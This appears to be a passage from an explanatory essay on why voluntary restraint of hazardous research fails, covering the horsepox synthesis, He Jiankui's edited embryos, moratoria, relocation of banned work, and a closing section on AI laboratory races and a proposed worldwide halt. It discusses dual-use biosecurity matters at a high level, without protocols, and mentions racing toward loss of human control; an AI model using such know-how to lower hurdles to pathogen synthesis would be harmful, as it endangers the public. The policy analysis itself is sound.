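People who want to stop early often argue that research creates its own momentum. Scientists build careers on it, companies invest, and each step makes the next easier. Devaraj and colleagues think that once someone had enclosed mirror machinery in a membrane, it could be hard to stop anyone from making a living cell, especially if researchers or companies were already committed to it. They also doubt that anyone would build a cell that cannot reproduce if going further were forbidden.

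A series of reviews protects much less if people become more committed as the research proceeds, as a calculation with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose that research must pass five independent reviews before it reaches a dangerous result, and that each has a 30% chance of wrongly letting it through. The research passes all five about 0.24% of the time. If growing investment raises the chance of approval to 45% at the second review, then 60%, 75% and 90%, the research passes all five 5.5% of the time, more than twenty times as often. If twenty countries each ran such a process independently, the chance that at least one let the work through would rise from about 5% without this effect to 67% with it.

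Scientists sometimes stop a line of research that already has momentum. Several of those who warned against mirror bacteria had once hoped to create them, and they recognised the danger partly because they understood the research. A blanket ban on the early work might have left nobody able to give the warning. Harvard also abandoned its balloon project after years of preparation. However, the researchers in both cases gave up a goal that was still far off, and none of them owed investors a return.

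Solar geoengineering is more exposed to this pressure. Stardust's investors stand to profit mainly if governments eventually buy its technology, which gives the company a reason to promote its use. Deployment would add a stronger pressure, because temperatures could rise rapidly within a few years if the droplets were offsetting a large amount of warming and someone stopped replacing them. A country could easily reverse a small programme, but after decades of rising emissions it might not dare to stop.

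A size limit on experiments would therefore be safer if each increase in scale required a new decision by people with no stake in the research, and if companies could not own the methods being tested. For mirror life, the equivalent decision should come before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, while only a few laboratories, including Zhu's, have a reason to want one.

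## Making restraint hold when someone goes ahead

Nobody is known to be trying to finish a mirror organism, but voluntary restraint lasts only until one capable person decides to go ahead. For example, a Canadian virologist published the synthesis of an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, and a Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited.

### The horsepox synthesis

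Vaccination wiped out smallpox by 1980, and the virus now officially exists only in one American and one Russian laboratory. Horsepox, a close relative, is thought to be harmless to people and extinct in nature. David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleague Ryan Noyce rebuilt it from DNA they ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work because it hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine.

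NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that the horsepox DNA cost about $100,000 and that the team had infectious virus by the summer of 2016. Tonix announced the project in March 2017, and the paper appeared in January 2018. Critics worried less about horsepox itself than about the method, which someone could use to recreate smallpox.

Evans seems to have followed the rules that applied to him. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for work with all but the least dangerous human pathogens, whoever funds it. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans write that they obtained all the institutional approvals they needed and that four federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request.

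Yet Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, says that neither Canadian nor American oversight of dual-use research covered the synthesis. But Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, describe a Canadian rule requiring research institutions to plan how to manage risks, including those of dual-use research. Both accounts can be right if the university had to consider misuse but no outsider had to decide whether the project was worth the risk.

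American rules would probably have allowed the work too. The dual-use policy of the time listed recreating an extinct agent as an outcome of concern, but it covered only fifteen agents, and horsepox was not one of them. Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) suggested that some European Union countries might have barred the work. The July 2026 American definition could cover such an experiment, but the ban applies only to federally funded work, and Tonix had no federal funding.

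Several organisations knew part of what Evans was doing before he finished. In 2015 he told a WHO working group, in a conflict-of-interest disclosure, that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a poxvirus. In March 2016 he asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a natural horsepox sample to compare with a virus he was working on. But he did not tell the WHO's smallpox research committee, on which he served, until that November, when the virus already existed. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist attending his first committee meeting, called the synthesis "a unilateral act".

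Evans had traced the CDC's sample in 2014 and says the agency would have supplied it for research. He did not pursue it because he feared that a forgotten restriction on the virus, which came from Mongolian horses, might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that the company learned of the sample only in February 2017 and that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known. Evans says he thought they had discussed it. On Lederman's account, an earlier conversation between the two men about the sample could have prevented the synthesis.

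Journals had the last chance to intervene, but Evans needed only one to accept the paper, just as applicants who try several review boards need only one approval. A couple of journals did not want the paper, and at least one raised biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a special committee chaired by Grant McFadden, a poxvirus expert who knew Evans well and sat on the WHO committee. About half a dozen members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks and approved it without consulting outside security experts. Critics wrote to the journal asking it not to publish, or to hold back some details for a time, but one member saw their letters only a few days before publication.

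The WHO removed Evans from its smallpox committee in 2017, after he declared his work with Tonix. In January 2020 the company announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Hardly anyone reacted, according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020).

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which research that ought to be left alone goes ahead if even one scientist in a hundred pursues it. If each of 100 scientists had a 1% chance of wrongly starting such research, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so (computed). But probably far fewer than 100 groups could have made horsepox, and there is little evidence that any of them considered it and held back. The case resembles the model mainly because Evans could act alone, and the international committee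 best placed to advise him heard about it afterwards.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV by disabling a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent a father from passing it on. The girls therefore gained little in return for the risk of unintended genetic changes, which their own children could inherit.

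Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 banned using genetically altered embryos to start a pregnancy, but the penalties were weak. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, deliberately evaded supervision and used forged ethics documents. An honest funder or ethics committee would therefore have had no chance to refuse.

Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning. Some advised him against it, but he had already decided to go ahead. At least one heard about the pregnancy months before the birth. None of them made public what they knew. Scientists usually keep a colleague's unpublished work confidential, and no international body existed to receive such a report.

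In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two of his colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born. A Chinese law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

This case is closer to the unilateralist's curse than horsepox is in one respect, because others who could have gone ahead had visibly held back. Many laboratories had the editing tools and could have found a fertility clinic, and the organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But forging an ethics approval goes beyond disagreeing with colleagues, because it also prevents them from acting on their own judgement.

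### A moratorium or a regulated path

The organisers of the 2018 summit in Hong Kong, where He Jiankui presented his work, condemned the work but said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019, writing in *Nature*, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium instead. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the call to pause recombinant DNA research in 1974. The group proposed that for a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country should allow edited embryos to become children. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support at home.

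In 2020, a commission of American and British scientific academies said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could edit embryos reliably. It said the first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other way to have an unaffected child of their own.

The two sides agree that nobody should create gene-edited babies yet, but disagree about whether to set conditions for it in advance. Supporters say that clear standards give responsible scientists something to meet and regulators something to enforce. Opponents fear that people will treat conditions as permission. He Jiankui's case supports that fear, since he had cited a 2017 American report that said trials might be acceptable under strict conditions.

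The dispute remains unresolved in 2026. Three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company with about $30 million to study embryo editing, had looked for places where the work would be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. A 2020 survey found that no country explicitly permitted using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. Many other countries had no clear rule.

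A moratorium seems the better choice for now, because starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is an easy line to recognise and most couples at risk can already use embryo testing to avoid passing on a disease. But the moratorium proposed in 2019 would eventually let each country decide for itself, as would a regulated path. The unilateralist's curse would then return among states, because the country most favourable to embryo editing could go first.

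### Disagreement, gain and malice

A person may go ahead because she disagrees about the risks, because she expects to gain, or because she wants to do harm. A remedy for one of these motives can be useless against another.

The unilateralist's curse describes a problem of honest disagreement, and the best remedy is to pool judgement. A researcher who wants to do good should welcome evidence that she has misjudged an experiment. The WHO committee could have offered Evans such evidence before he began, and Lederman's account suggests that simply exchanging facts might have been enough.

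Pooling judgments does little to restrain companies that stand to gain from going ahead. Suppose ten companies all agree that a project would do more harm than good, but the first to finish will earn $10 million and bear only a small part of the harm. Each may still go ahead, partly because it expects that another will if it doesn't. They need a common rule with a penalty that reflects the chance of being caught. To outweigh the gain, the penalty must exceed $40 million if that chance is one in four, and $1 billion if it is one in 100. Few companies could pay $1 billion, so better detection may deter them more than larger fines.

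Governments sometimes create the reward for hazardous work themselves, and removing that reward is easier than catching everyone who pursues it. Under American law at the time, a company that won approval for a new smallpox vaccine could receive a voucher for faster review of another drug, and could sell the voucher. Tonix mentioned this in a press release and told investors that such vouchers had sold for as much as $125 million. Koblentz thought the business case was poor. He cites an estimate of $750 million to $1.75 billion for developing a new smallpox vaccine and a factory to make it, and points out that the government did not want a new vaccine and already stockpiled a safer type.

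Discussion and fines will not stop someone who wants to start an epidemic, so the main remedy is to deny that person the organism, the DNA and the know-how. Screening DNA orders serves this purpose. Well-meaning researchers can undermine these controls by publishing information an attacker lacks. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that publishing the synthesis of horsepox lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, and calls for more openness about such experiments and stronger oversight. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, reply that the work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which rules out some attackers.

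McFadden called the technical advance fairly minor, while Endy said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. These judgements are partly compatible, because a paper can help a skilled team considerably and an amateur hardly at all. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that media coverage of horsepox spelled out the implications for anyone who had missed them. Critics who object in public therefore risk advertising the danger, which is a reason to give them a confidential way to raise concerns before publication.

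Motives are often mixed. Evans said that "someone had to bite the bullet" and that his methods would help develop vaccines and cancer treatments. He also said he would not profit personally from a vaccine, though he worked as a consultant for Tonix. David Relman, who tried to stop the publication, saw obvious conflicts of interest. A practical test is to ask what would make a researcher stop. If learning that most experts think the work harmful would be enough, the problem is disagreement. If she would stop only when her rivals also had to, the problem is competition. If she would just hide the work better, she needs to be caught or denied the means to do it.

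### Whether a ban moves the work abroad

Giordano and DiEuliis oppose an American ban on gain-of-function research partly because they expect it to help rival states. They don't support this prediction with figures on projects that have moved abroad or would move.

A ban can reduce the danger even if some of the work moves abroad. Let r be the number of dangerous projects that start abroad for each one the ban stops at home, and m the risk of a foreign project divided by the risk of a domestic one. The ban lowers the world's risk as long as r × m is less than 1. If a quarter of the projects move to laboratories that are twice as dangerous, the ban removes half the risk those projects posed. If half move to laboratories three times as dangerous, the risk rises by half. Supporters of a ban need to know how much work would move and how safe the new laboratories would be. They should also count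 any foreign projects that the ban prevents, because laboratories abroad may be less eager to copy work that leading American laboratories have stopped.

The best evidence on relocation comes from other fields. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output in the field then fell 35% to 40% below what it would otherwise have been, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It later recovered, largely through researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners. The economists' study measured American papers, so it doesn't establish how much work moved abroad.

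Fertility medicine is a clearer case of relocation. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that combined DNA from three people. American regulators could not approve the procedure, so his team carried out part of the treatment in Mexico. Preventive has reportedly searched for a suitable country, which suggests that embryo editing could move abroad too. Dangerous virus research probably moves more slowly, because it needs a high-containment laboratory and trained staff, while a clinic can send a patient or an embryo abroad fairly easily.

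An American company paid for the horsepox synthesis in Canada, but probably not to avoid American rules. Those rules would not have prevented the work, and Lederman already knew Evans as an expert on poxviruses. Fouchier resumed his bird flu work in 2013 while American-funded colleagues waited, but his laboratory was already in the Netherlands. Neither case supports the claim that a national ban merely moves research, though both show that work can continue where a rule does not apply.

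### What can bind private and foreign actors

A statute can cover people who don't need public money. Koblentz wants American dual-use oversight to include private research, and warns that the current exemption encourages scientists with the most controversial projects to seek private funding. The federal share of American spending on basic research fell below half in 2013. He adds that a crowdfunding campaign for a glowing plant raised $484,000 in less than two months, nearly five times what the horsepox DNA cost. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein 2023) uses horsepox to raise the same concern. But Canada's law already applied to Evans regardless of who paid him, and extending a law to everyone helps only if it requires someone to consider the right danger.

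Narrow criminal laws have a different difficulty, which is that they clearly forbid making a virus such as smallpox but do not restrict the publication of a method that would help someone make it. In 2004 the United States made it a crime to make or possess the smallpox virus, even for American citizens abroad. The law also covers derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. According to Berger and colleagues, this alarmed poxvirus researchers, because most of the viruses they study are at least that similar to smallpox. Noyce and Evans prefer laws of this kind, which regulate dangerous products and leave the technology alone.

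Control over materials is strongest when only a few suppliers have a material and it has no substitute. The CDC could set conditions on its horsepox sample, but Evans didn't need the sample because he could synthesize the virus. He Jiankui used tools that many ordinary laboratories buy, so no supplier had much reason to question him. Funding conditions can cover some private projects through universities, as they would under the NIH's draft biosafety rules, but they don't bind a company with its own money and laboratory, such as the private geoengineering firms.

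Liability would make laboratories pay for the risks they impose on others. A government could require them to insure against starting a pandemic, so that the premium would discourage the most dangerous work. But the premium would depend almost entirely on disputed estimates. At $1 million per death, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 expected deaths would imply about $2 billion per laboratory-year, and the lowest figure based on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's estimate $3 million (both computed). No insurer could cover a severe pandemic in full. Courts would also have to trace the pandemic to a laboratory, which is one reason Giordano and DiEuliis want better forensic methods for tracing an outbreak's origin.

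Treaties can bind states that other countries' laws cannot reach. The smallpox regime is an encouraging example, though it covers a single virus that no longer circulates and that states had already agreed to eradicate. Only two laboratories may hold the virus, the WHO oversees research on it, and WHO guidance says that nobody else should have more than 20% of the genome. But Noyce and Evans say that most biologists do not know about this guidance. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention covers far more, but it has no inspection system because negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. It also permits peaceful research, so inspectors might have found no violation in Edmonton.

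Verification is hard in biology because a dangerous experiment can be done in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Giordano and DiEuliis propose an international registry of gain-of-function studies and outside monitoring of their results. These would help with researchers who are honest about their work, but someone like He Jiankui would not register. The people most likely to discover a hidden project are colleagues, suppliers and clinic staff. The academies' commission recommended an international mechanism for receiving concerns about such projects. It would need to alert a regulator quickly and protect the people who report.

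### Competing AI laboratories and a proposed halt

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies developing advanced artificial intelligence. It models three identical laboratories as they progress from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its AI more capable and 5% to safety. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. At full speed the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would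 be best for all three, the others slow only a little, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6%, so slowing alone achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would. The laboratories in the model race because of competition and already agree about the danger, so pooling their judgement would not solve the problem.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a much broader restraint, an eventual worldwide halt to dangerous AI development that could last decades. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to impose the halt. They would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, which should be easier to find than a small biology laboratory. Barnett and Scher consider the alternatives, including light regulation and an American national project, too dangerous, but concede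 that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control, and recommend that the United States both take its own safety measures and cooperate with China.

Narrower controls require less of governments and companies. Six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. A halt would address the race directly, but rival states would have to agree to it and verify compliance. The benefit of slowing down also depends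 on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule can remove only about 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main scenario. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model can explain why laboratories race as fast as Gan assumes.
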